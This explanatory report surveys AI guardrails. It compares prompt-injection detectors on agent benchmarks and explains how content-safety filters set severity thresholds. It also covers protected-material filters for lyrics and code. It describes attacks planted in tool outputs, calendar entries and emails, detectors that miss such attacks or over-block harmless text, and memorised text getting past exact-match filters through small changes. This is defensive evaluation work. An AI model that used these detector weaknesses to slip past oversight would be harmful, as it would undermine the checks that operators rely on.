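Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is the easiest to examine, because Meta publishes the classifier itself. It comes in two sizes, which Meta lists as 86 million and 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Meta built both on small language models from Microsoft. It trained them on harmless web text and ordinary prompts, public collections of jailbreaks and injections, attacks it generated, and attacks that had worked in red-teaming of earlier versions. Meta evaluated the classifiers in eight languages, including Hindi and Thai, though the smaller one is noticeably weaker outside English. Each can read 512 tokens at a time, or roughly a page of text, so a developer has to split longer documents and scan each piece separately.

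Meta's accuracy figures also show that a filter can score well on a common measure and still miss most attacks. On a private test of English jailbreaks, version 1 had an AUC of 0.987, meaning that a randomly chosen attack had a 98.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Yet when Meta set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless texts were flagged, version 1 caught just 21.2% of the attacks. A few harmless texts had scored as high as the attacks, so limiting false alarms to 1% meant setting the threshold above most attacks' scores. Version 2 has an AUC of 0.998 and, at the same false-alarm rate, catches 97.5% of attacks in its larger size and 88.7% in its smaller one. Meta attributes the improvement to a change in training that penalises overconfidence about harmless prompts.

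*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a package of three guardrails for AI agents that Meta uses in its systems, one of which is Prompt Guard 2. The second uses a language model to audit the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has diverted it from its task, and the third checks the code the agent writes for security flaws. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the package cut the success rate of attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, from 17.6% to 1.7% across ten language models. Over 80% of those attacks failed even without a guardrail, so AgentDojo's fixed attacks were not a severe test. The auditor alone caught 83% of attacks in a private dataset, with 2.5% false positives.

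Google's Model Armor, a filtering service that works with models from any company, reports a confidence level for each detection. Customers can choose to act only on high-confidence detections, on medium and above, or on all of them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting with high or medium and warns that the most sensitive setting can produce many false alarms. The service checks each prompt without the rest of the conversation. It also doesn't decode base-64, so it can't properly check a document that a developer has already encoded for spotlighting.

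Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026) show how fast these products change. In May 2025, all of Model Armor's filters accepted up to 2,000 tokens. The limit for attack detection rose to 10,000 that July and to 65,536 in August 2026, which is 128 times Prompt Guard 2's limit. Google has tested the attack filter in nine languages. It announced improvements to reduce false positives at least four times between January and October 2026, and in September it added rules that let customers exempt specific words and phrases. These changes suggest that false positives were a nuisance, but neither the overview nor the release notes give a false positive rate or a detection rate.

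Amazon includes prompt attacks as a category in its content filters, alongside hate, insults, sex, violence and misconduct, and the customer sets the strength of each. The filter comes in two versions, Classic and Standard. Standard also detects attempts to extract the system message, and AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* calls it "more robust" without saying by how much. Classic covers English, French and Spanish. According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Standard covers more than 80 languages and variants, but Amazon has tuned the filter for 17 of them and only tested it in the others. Amazon says the guardrails are ineffective in any language not on the list.

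### Trigger words in harmless text

If most training examples that contain the word "ignore" are attacks, a classifier may learn to react to that word and give little weight to the rest of the sentence. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, call this over-defence. In one of their examples, a leading open detector from the company ProtectAI classed a programmer's question as an attack: "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?"

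To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and again in a collection of ordinary prompts, then compared the two ranks:

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

Here R_b(w) is the rank of word w among ordinary prompts and R_m(w) is its rank among attacks, with 1 for the most frequent word. A word that ranks 3,000th in ordinary prompts and 40th in attacks scores 2,960 and becomes a candidate trigger. A language model and then three people with security expertise removed the candidates unrelated to attacks, which left 113. Li and Liu had the language model write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, 113 for each number of words, and checked all 339 by hand.

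NotInject contains only harmless sentences, so every alarm on it is false. All four open detectors in the first evaluation, including version 1 of Prompt Guard, correctly classified fewer than 60% of the sentences. Lakera's commercial detector and Meta's Llama Guard 3 did far better, but both were weaker at catching real attacks. Ordinary users would set off false alarms less often than these figures suggest, because few people put three trigger words in one sentence.

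Li and Liu base their remedy on the observation that a single word cannot be an attack. They trained a classifier, fed it every token in its vocabulary one at a time, and recorded which ones it flagged. They then generated 1,000 harmless texts containing random combinations of the flagged tokens and added them to the training data. The resulting detector, InjecGuard, had an average accuracy of more than 83% across attacks, ordinary prompts and NotInject, about the same as GPT-4o.

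Later work has made the test more realistic. *CAPTURE* (2025) puts the NotInject words into harmless requests for a particular application, such as one about films or the stock market. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) measures false alarms on documents that a chatbot looks up. Its combination of several defences still interfered with 5.7% of harmless documents, mostly because they contained language resembling instructions, as technical manuals do.

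Newer filters react much less to trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 2.65% of those with three. Granite, the worst of the group, went from 1.77% to 10.62%, while ShieldGemma flagged nothing. But several of these filters mainly judge whether content is harmful, so they have little reason to react to a word like "ignore". Their good scores don't show that the problem is solved for filters that look for attacks.

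### Tests on fixed sets of attacks

Developers usually choose a detector by its score on a public test set. In 2025 Mozilla.ai tested several open detectors for *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, using BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and other texts with instructions planted in them. It concluded that PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) was effective against indirect injection. In the email test, 79% of PIGuard's alarms were correct. But the harmless examples came from a different collection, WildGuardMix, so the test didn't measure how PIGuard would treat an ordinary email.

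Liu tested whether such scores predict what happens inside an agent. AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, both include the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran these sequences without a language model, so every tool output was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted known attacks in places where a third party could write, such as a calendar entry or a product name, ran the same calls again, and counted an output as an attack if it had changed. Fifteen open detectors then classified the outputs as harmless or as attacks.

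The table lists seven of them. False alarms are measured at each detector's normal threshold, and detection rates at a threshold that allows 1% false positives on the relevant test set. This strict limit makes sense because an agent reads far more harmless outputs than attacks.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped by a false alarm | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Attacks caught: BIPIA |
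|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

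PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among them, but those attacks came from the same source and were placed in the same kinds of email and table. Although PIGuard was built to reduce over-defence, it stopped well over half of AgentDojo's tasks. It gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. That message contains no instruction, so trigger words of the type Li and Liu studied are at most part of the explanation. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and leaving only the values cut PIGuard's false-alarm rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, which suggests that it was reacting largely to an unfamiliar format.

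A further comparison suggests that training on similar-looking input helped detectors, while having seen an attack's wording did not. PIGuard had seen 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent tests, had seen none of the attacks in any form, but its makers had trained it on documents and tool outputs containing planted instructions.

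Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on AgentDojo tended to do so on τ-bench too, so a developer can learn a lot about a detector's false alarms with little effort by running it on an agent's own harmless outputs. Detection was less predictable, as a detector's rank for catching attacks on one of these two agent tests only weakly predicted its rank on the other.

Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5% of jailbreaks in Meta's own test but only 10.4% of the BIPIA injections in Liu's, with the same limit on false positives. Both figures can be right because Meta tested direct jailbreaks, whereas many of the BIPIA attacks are inconspicuous requests inside an email or table, a type that Meta stopped trying to label. Apart from PIGuard, no detector tested caught more than 39% of injections that ask the model to do an unrelated, harmless task.

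Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as judges. The prompt told them what the user had asked for and asked whether anything in the tool output was meant to get something else done. In the agent tests, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks. That is respectable for models with no special training, but the best detectors caught more and are a fraction of the size.

A detector can keep attackers' success rate low simply by blocking everything. *PIArena* (2026) shows this with questions about scientific papers. With no defence, a standard combination of injection techniques succeeded 28% of the time. Prompt Guard reduced that to 25% and PIGuard to 22%, with no loss of useful answers when there was no attack. DataSentinel, a detector based on a language model, reduced it to 1%, but the score for useful answers fell from 0.28 to 0.04. Attention Tracker stopped every attack,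 but its score for useful answers was zero.

Larger detectors do well on at least some attacks. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports tests on 150 attacks and 150 harmless queries from Tensor Trust, a dataset that grew out of an online game. At the usual threshold, one very small model missed 89% of the attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, three of five models with at least 3 billion parameters caught between 96% and 99%, and the other two caught about 80%. That rate allows only one or two false alarms among the 150 harmless queries, so the threshold behind those figures depends on very few texts. One guardrail in the study treated cut-off answers as "harmless", which lowered its detection rate to 55%.

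None of these studies covers the commercial filters from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and tests of those filters contradict one another. The consultancy Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* found that all three blocked between 95% and 97% of its test prompts. GuardionAI, which sells a competing filter, reports much lower detection rates in *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 27.9% of attacks, Google's Model Armor 10.7% and Amazon's Bedrock 5.7%, with false positive rates of 2.4%, 4.7% and 0.3%. GuardionAI's own product caught 84.6% but also flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts, so its lead comes partly from flagging more prompts overall. NeuralTrust, another competitor, compared products at equal false positive rates and, unlike GuardionAI, found that Bedrock detected jailbreaks much better than Prompt Shields.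 It placed its own filter 18 percentage points above Bedrock and 59 above Prompt Shields.

Some of the disagreement must come from the choice of prompts, and both competitors gain from a poor result for the large vendors. Liu's findings suggest that rankings would change with the test set even without bias. A company choosing among the three would learn more from testing them on a few hundred of its own prompts and documents, with some known attacks added, than from any of these rankings.

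## How do content-safety filters decide what is objectionable?

Companies disagree about what counts as too violent or hateful. A newspaper's archive has to include accounts of murders that a homework helper for children might block. A content-safety filter therefore starts as a written policy, which its developer has to turn into a program that classifies any text.

### From a policy to a verdict

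Developers usually define categories of harm, collect examples that people have labeled according to those definitions, train a classifier on them, and choose the score above which the filter acts. OpenAI built the classifiers behind its Moderation API this way, using thousands of examples. As in ordinary refusal training, the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer the rules from the labeled texts. Some developers use public collections of examples. *Foundation Models as Guardrails*, by Nguyen, Kavumba and colleagues, lists several, including WildGuardMix, which has 92,000 labeled examples in 13 risk categories.

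Many current filters are themselves language models. Meta's Llama Guard generates the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as a score.

Developers usually judge a filter by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful texts that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. F1 depends on the threshold, so a badly placed threshold can give a decent classifier a low score. In *Safety Reconstructed*, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 86.8 out of 100 on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and answers, by a measure that averages over all possible thresholds. At the standard threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 25.2%. It had apparently scored most harmful texts higher than the harmless ones but scored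 many of the harmful texts below 0.5.

The right balance between missed cases and false alarms depends on how common harmful content is and how much a missed case costs. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, expresses the total cost as

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × M

where π is the share of content that is harmful, FA is the false positive rate, M is the share of harmful content that the filter misses, and λ is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one missed case. Hu tested several general-purpose language models as moderators. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of harmless texts and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. Out of 1,000 messages of which 50 are harmful, OLMo would get about 120 wrong and Qwen about 181. But if missing a harmful message is ten times as bad as a false alarm, Qwen is the better choice, with a cost of 220 against 364.

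### Microsoft's categories and severity levels

Microsoft Foundry checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Model Armor's levels instead describe the classifier's confidence.

Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for Azure AI Content Safety assigns the numbers 2, 4 and 6 to low, medium and high severity. In Microsoft's definitions, low severity covers prejudiced views, mild depictions in fiction and accounts of personal experience. Medium severity covers graphic depictions, bullying and content that promotes harmful acts. High severity covers extremist content, explicit depictions and the endorsement of serious harm. Safe text can still mention these subjects, for example in news or medicine.

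Suppose a customer asks the travel company's chatbot for a short crime story set in Lisbon, and the model writes: "The guard struck the smuggler twice and left him bleeding on the quay." This is violence in fiction, without any praise for it, so it should count as low severity. What happens next depends on the company's threshold for violence:

| Threshold | Severities that the filter blocks | What happens to the story |
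|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high | The filter blocks it |
| Medium | Medium and high | The customer receives it |
| High | High only | The customer receives it |

If the customer asked for a gorier version and the classifier rated it medium, the story would get through only at the High threshold.

Microsoft's documentation mistakenly calls Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive". The same table correctly explains that Low flags content "at low severity and higher" and that High flags only the most severe content. The confusion probably arises because each setting is named after the mildest content it blocks, but readers may take the name to mean the strength of the filter. Microsoft's troubleshooting advice repeats the error, suggesting that a filter may block legitimate content because its level is set "too restrictively" at High. A company that switched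 from High to Low on this advice would get more false alarms.

Microsoft says the default threshold is medium for text and low for images. Only customers with the company's approval can turn these checks off for the models it sells directly.

A low threshold, which blocks even low-severity content, is a poor choice for some services. Microsoft's low-severity category for self-harm includes people describing their own experiences and seeking professional help. Its example is a bereaved person who mentions thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. At the Low setting, the filter would block that message before the model could respond. The low-severity category for hate also includes text that praises or defends an identity group.

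### Built-in categories or a policy read at run time

OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma have built-in categories of objectionable content. ShieldGemma, for example, covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. These filters are usually fast and cheap to run, and the customer doesn't have to write a policy. But if a company wants different rules, someone has to label new examples and retrain the classifier.

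OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a written policy with each text it checks, so a developer can change the rules by editing the policy. It returns its reasoning with its verdict. OpenAI has published ready-made policies for services with teenage users, covering subjects such as dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. It recommends the model for new kinds of harm, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for developers with few training examples, when speed is not the priority.

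Filters that take custom rules as input can be much more flexible than filters with built-in categories. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on DynaBench, a set of conversations with custom rules. Qwen3Guard-8B, which has built-in categories, caught 2.25% of the violations, while DynaGuard-8B, which takes the rules as input, caught 68.91%. The test puts Qwen3Guard at a disadvantage because some DynaBench rules, such as a ban on emojis, have little to do with safety. Still, a company with such a rule could not enforce it with Qwen3Guard.

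A model can read a policy and still misapply it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model judged each text under several policies at once and succeeded only if every verdict was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard succeeded on 46.3% of texts, GPT-5 on 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, on 52.2%.

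*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task with 1,000 conversations and policies averaging about 20 rules. In 54.0% of cases where each rule stood alone, the best model, GPT-5.5, identified exactly the rules a conversation had broken. This fell to 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and to 12.9% when the policy used invented concepts. Even one wrong rule makes the whole answer count as wrong, so a filter that only has to detect whether a conversation broke any rule should do better. But the fall from 54.0% to 35.3% matters to ordinary companies, whose policies are likely to contain exceptions.

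A model can also apply the rules it learned in training instead of the policy it is given. *SingGuard* (2026) reports tests with policies that reversed the usual verdict on a text. The most accurate version of the SingGuard filter was right 72.2% of the time when the policy allowed something normally forbidden, but only 57.0% when it forbade something normally allowed. A company that wants to add restrictions therefore has reason to test them before relying on a written policy.

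Inconsistency is another weakness. Hu tested four general-purpose models on three test sets. Rewording the instructions changed whether a model leaned towards false alarms or missed cases in only one of the twelve combinations of model and test set, but swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" changed it in four. A classifier with built-in categories avoids this problem because the customer writes no instructions.

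The written reasoning helps a developer see why a policy is failing, but it is not a reliable record of how the model reached its verdict. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain language that does not reflect the policy supplied. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations from three families of filters with the passages that justified a verdict and found less than 15% overlap. The comparison counted shared words, so a sound explanation in different words would also have scored badly.

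Microsoft offers a compromise between the two designs. According to its *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, customers can train a classifier for their own category, or define a pattern for a newly emerging harm without training one. Both options are in preview.

### Checking prompts, answers or both

A harmful request often gets a harmless answer because the model refuses. In TRACE, 57% of the prompts were harmful, but only 45% of the answers were. Two of the four models that wrote those answers had been altered to stop them refusing, so the gap should be wider for an ordinary commercial model.

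A filter on prompts blocks many requests that the model would have declined anyway. It saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but it cannot catch harm that appears only in the answer, such as a violent scene in reply to an innocent request for a story. A filter on answers can catch that scene and let the model's refusals through.

Using both a prompt filter and an answer filter can catch harmful exchanges that one filter would miss, but it can also block more harmless ones. If the prompt filter blocks 3% of harmless exchanges and the answer filter blocks 2%, together they block between 3% and 5%, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

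Filters usually judge prompts more accurately than answers. The 18 filters that Wu and colleagues tested had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts and 70.5% on final answers. They did worst, at 66.3%, on the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. That reasoning can contain dangerous details even when the model refuses in its final answer, which matters if an application displays the reasoning.

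A filter may misjudge an answer because of the question that prompted it. If someone asks how to hurt a neighbour and the model declines, the answer is harmless, but the filter may still flag it because of the request. *Safety Reconstructed* found that the prompt changed the verdict on the answer in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other filters. The paper's own filter, LLaDA-Guard, reduced this to 6%. Filters that use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers largely avoided the problem.

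### Judging an unfinished answer

When an application streams an answer, the filter has to judge the text before it is complete. What looks like a threat may turn out to be a line in a play, and a harmless introduction may lead to something dangerous. Acting too early interrupts a legitimate answer, but by the time a late filter acts, the user has already read the harmful part.

*Safety Reconstructed* shows that filters' verdicts on partial text can be unstable. It revealed prompts to several filters 10% at a time, and the filters' estimates of harm often jumped from low to nearly certain when a suspicious phrase appeared. In one prompt, moving the request for credit card details within the sentence could reverse the verdict. The experiment used prompts, but a filter checking a streamed answer also has to judge incomplete text.

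Waiting for the complete answer before checking it does not always help. When the researchers added harmless filler to a prompt, several filters did much worse if the harmful part came early in a long text. A final check could therefore miss harmful content near the beginning that an earlier check might have caught.

A developer can hold back each piece of text until the filter has checked it, but this delays the answer. To avoid the delay, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation and intervenes if the tool detects something unsafe.

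### What recent tests found

The table compares five filters that anyone can download. ToxicChat contains real users' questions to a chatbot, and the OpenAI Moderation set dates from 2022. TRACE contains 1,993 prompts and 5,000 answers in English and Chinese. PHTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito, so flagging any of them is a mistake. The TRACE figures come from Wu and colleagues. OpenAI measured gpt-oss-safeguard on ToxicChat and the OpenAI Moderation set, and the remaining figures come from *Safety Reconstructed*.

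| Filter | ToxicChat, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | TRACE prompts, F1 | TRACE answers, F1 | PHTest, false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 51.2% | 73.7% | 66.5% | 62.9% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 68.3% | 78.9% | 60.5% | 57.9% | 10.2% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 70.6% | 72.6% | 86.4% | 69.9% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 68.9% | 68.5% | 88.4% | 83.6% | 19.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 79.9% | 82.9% | 87.0% | 81.4% | No figure |

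OpenAI wrote the policies for its own tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, which probably helped the model's scores, but the model also did well on TRACE, which outsiders ran. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard catch a lot of harmful content partly because they react strongly to alarming words. Llama Guard 4 raises fewer false alarms on PHTest but misses more harmful content. Newer filters are not always better, since Llama Guard 4 also scored below the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on TRACE.

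In TRACE, two filters outside this table had the most balanced error rates. For prompts, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of harmful ones and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. For answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% of harmful ones and flagged 14.8% of harmless ones.

ShieldGemma's results vary widely between tests. Wu and colleagues found that it blocked far too much harmless content, but Hu found that it missed 50.2% of harmful items, while Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%. Hu attributes this to ShieldGemma covering only four kinds of harm, which excluded many of the test items. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the smallest ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. The smallest Llama Guard 3 blocked about as many harmful questions but also 6.4% of harmless ones, and OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46% of the harmful questions and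 almost none of the harmless ones.

Differences in size, threshold and instructions may explain some of these contradictions. None of the tests is enough to determine which filter a particular company should use.

General-purpose models can now rival specialised filters. They took two of the top three places in *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test that covers several media. The largest, MiMo-V2.5, scored 91.9 on a combined measure of safety, usefulness and reliability, while the best specialised filter in that comparison, OmniGuard-7B, scored 86.0. Small general-purpose models are much less suitable. The six that Hu tested flagged an average of 32.9% of harmless content, more than any of the four specialised filters did. One of the six, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85%.

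A developer can pass uncertain cases to human reviewers if the filter tends to be less confident when it is wrong. When Hu removed the half of the items each model was least confident about, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong, because it was confident about many of its mistakes.

### When the labels are in dispute

All these scores are valid only if the labels are right, and people can disagree about labels even under a detailed policy. Microsoft's definitions rate violent terms in a historical context as safe, but rate historical references to genocide as medium, even when they don't endorse it. Two careful people could therefore label the same school essay differently, and at the default threshold the filter would allow it under one label and block it under the other.

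Test sets also define objectionable content differently. Hu combined seven of them, including one that labels whether an action is immoral, which is different from whether a text is unsafe. In another, ToxiGen, people rated the toxicity of statements about social groups from 1 to 5. Hu counted ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out every statement rated 3. This gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases, which a filter in use also has to decide.

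Experts agreed closely when labeling 145 prompts for *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025), with a kappa of 0.89. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. But a filter should refuse all but ten of those prompts, so the figure gives little idea of how much people would disagree about milder material.

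Test sets increasingly use labels from language models. In TRACE, three models voted on each text, and people intervened only when none of the models that voted for the winning label could support it with an exact quotation. This is cheaper than employing people for every label, but it may favour filters that make the same mistakes as the voting models. When Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 check 150 labels, the two models agreed with each other slightly more (kappa 0.92) than either did with the original labels (0.89 and 0.87).

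### Other languages and unfamiliar text

Microsoft trained and tested its text filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It says the filters can work in many other languages, but accuracy and false positive rates may vary. It advises customers to run their own tests. Young cites earlier studies in which filters did consistently worse on non-English text.

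In TRACE, however, 17 of the 18 filters had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, whose F1 fell from 69.1% in English to 57.4% in Chinese. Wu and colleagues sampled the prompts in each language separately, so the Chinese ones may have been easier.

The greater concern is languages with little training data. OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger version answered 85.3% of the questions correctly in Spanish but only 60.2% in Yoruba. The exam did not test content filtering, as OpenAI points out, but a model that understands less Yoruba is likely to judge Yoruba text less accurately.

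Filters can also fail on English that differs from their training examples. Young tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts, most of them from public collections. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy and was right about 91.0% of the public prompts, but only 33.8% of the 145 that Young added. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was just 6.5 percentage points less accurate on Young's new prompts than on the public ones.

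The fall from 91.0% to 33.8% may be partly because some filters had seen the public prompts in training, as Young suspects. But the new prompts were also harder. Many of them presented harmful requests as business or research, while the public collections included hundreds of ordinary conversations, which are easy to classify. Young's figures don't show how much of the fall came from each cause.

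Two of the ten filters, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, sometimes answered a harmful request instead of returning a verdict on it. An ordinary classifier could not fail this way.

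## How do protected-material filters work, and how much copying do they stop?

A language model asked for a love song might write a new one or reproduce the chorus of a current hit. The wording alone does not show which it did, so a protected-material filter can detect the copying only if its collection of known works includes the hit.

Models reproduce existing works because they memorise parts of their training data. They are most likely to memorise text that appears more than once in that data, as Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues explain in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022). Popular lyrics and famous novels are especially likely to be memorised because they appear on many websites. Developers can delete duplicates before training, but a model may still memorise something it has seen once. A stricter method, differentially private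 training, provably prevents a model from memorising individual examples, but it produces worse models, and no leading language model used it in 2022. Output filters are a way to deal with the text that models still memorise.

In Microsoft's system, the text filter searches an index of songs, news articles, recipes and selected web content, and returns "true" or "false". A result of "true" shows only that the text resembles a known work. The customer may have a licence for that work or a legal right to quote it, so Shao (2024), in *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*, goes too far in saying that "true" identifies the text as a "Copyright Violation".

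Microsoft tells developers to run the filter on the model's answers, not on users' prompts. A request for a song's lyrics usually contains no lyrics to match, and the model may refuse or offer a summary instead. When a prompt does contain lyrics, the user may be a songwriter who wants help with a draft or a student who wants to know what a verse means.

### Microsoft's limits for text

Microsoft documents four categories of protected text, each with its own limit:

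| Category | Acceptable | Protected material |
|---|---|---|
| Song lyrics | A short, relevant excerpt of up to 11 words | More than 11 words, or a substantial part of the lyrics |
| News | A headline, a short excerpt, or a brief and factual summary | More than 200 characters copied from an article, or substantially similar to part of it |
| Recipes | Lists of ingredients and basic instructions | 40 characters or more of creative text, such as an anecdote about the dish |
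| Selected web content | A relevant excerpt of fewer than 200 characters | An excerpt of more than 200 characters, or a passage of that length that is substantially similar |

Suppose the index contains a song with the invented line "Carry me home along the harbour wall before the morning comes again". A customer asks the travel company's chatbot for a verse about Lisbon, and the model's answer includes the line without its last word. The excerpt has 11 words, so the filter should let the answer through, as long as the line is not a substantial part of the song. If the model includes "again", the excerpt has 12 words, so the filter should flag it.

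The shorter version of the line is 61 characters long, including spaces. That is well under the 200-character limit for a news article, but over the 40-character limit that would apply to a cook's story about a family recipe. Microsoft chose these limits, and they are not the legal threshold for infringement.

A program could not apply all of Microsoft's rules by counting matching words. Microsoft accepts a summary of a news article if it is relevant, brief, factual, clearly marked as a summary and does not paraphrase a substantial part of the article. Instructions for getting around a paywall count as protected material even if they copy nothing. Public-domain songs and articles are acceptable at any length, so the filter also needs to distinguish them from works still in copyright. The documentation does not explain how the filter makes these judgments, and it gives no rates for missed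 copies or false alarms.

The choice of works in the index probably matters more than the exact limits. The documentation defines "selected web content" as pages on webmd.com, a health information site, and books are not one of the four categories. Yet the same documentation recommends the filter to a marketing agency that wants to avoid "excerpts from books", and to an e-learning company worried about copying textbooks and academic papers. A developer who relied on those examples might believe the filter would catch a page of a novel.

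### Microsoft's index of public code

Microsoft has a separate filter for code. kenarcher (2024), in *Protected Material Detection for Code now in Preview*, describes it as comparing AI-generated code with all public repositories on GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code. But Microsoft warns that the index behind the Content Safety service ends on April 6, 2023, so the filter can't detect copying from code first published after that date. The gap is now more than three and a half years, and developers have trained many new models in that time.

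Even when a match is correct, the developer may not learn who wrote the code first or on what terms other people may use it. In a sample result from Microsoft, the filter finds a short program that lets a player move a rectangle around a window in five repositories, some of them collections of programming lessons. The licence field reads "NOASSERTION", a standard label for a licence that nobody has determined.

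### GitHub's duplicate detection

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has had a similar filter since June 2022. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), it blocks suggestions in which 150 or more characters (roughly four lines) match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Copied code therefore still matches if it is indented differently.

GitHub now says the check takes a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, and compares them with an index of all public repositories on its site. The surrounding code matters because Copilot often suggests only a line or two, and a short suggestion may complete a longer passage that matches somebody else's program.

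GitHub refreshes this index every few months, so it should be far more current than the one Microsoft documents for Content Safety. It still misses the newest code, private repositories and anything published outside GitHub. It may also point to code that the owner has since moved or deleted. Copilot does not check suggestions after a programmer edits them.

A company can set Copilot to block matching suggestions or to show them with links to the matching code and its licence. GitHub notes that some Copilot products do not support blocking and only show the references. Matches typically occur in less than 1% of suggestions. This figure counts only the matches the filter detects, so it is not an estimate of how much Copilot copies.

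### Why exact matching misses near-copies

If a filter blocks text for matching a short passage, it will also block common phrases and standard lines of code that many people have written independently. Raising the minimum match length reduces this problem but lets more copied passages through. At any length, a filter that requires an exact match can miss copied text with small changes.

Suppose a filter looks for 12 identical words in a row, and the model reproduces 21 words of a song but gets the eleventh wrong. The filter lets the passage through even though 20 of the 21 words are copied, because the error splits them into two runs of ten.

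Ippolito and colleagues tested this weakness in 2022 by building a filter that could not miss an exact copy of the sequences it stored. It worked while the model was writing:

1. The model proposed its next token.
2. The filter checked whether that token would complete a sequence of a fixed length, such as ten tokens, that also occurred in the training data.
3. If it would, the filter ruled out that token and the model had to choose another.

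Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training text at every step would have been far too slow, so the researchers stored the sequences in a Bloom filter. This is a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports a match for one that was not stored. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the table took 1.6 gigabytes when it held only sequences that occurred more than once, and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all of them.

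The models still reproduced memorised passages, but with small differences such as a misspelled word, changed punctuation or "&" in place of "and", after which the memorised text continued. This happens because when the filter rules out one token, the model can still output the next most likely one, which is often a slight variation on the original.

Ippolito and colleagues found the same problem in Copilot. With the filter on, Copilot stopped partway through a well-known function from the computer game Quake. In other trials, it produced the whole function with superficial changes, such as different variable names, and the filter did not block it.

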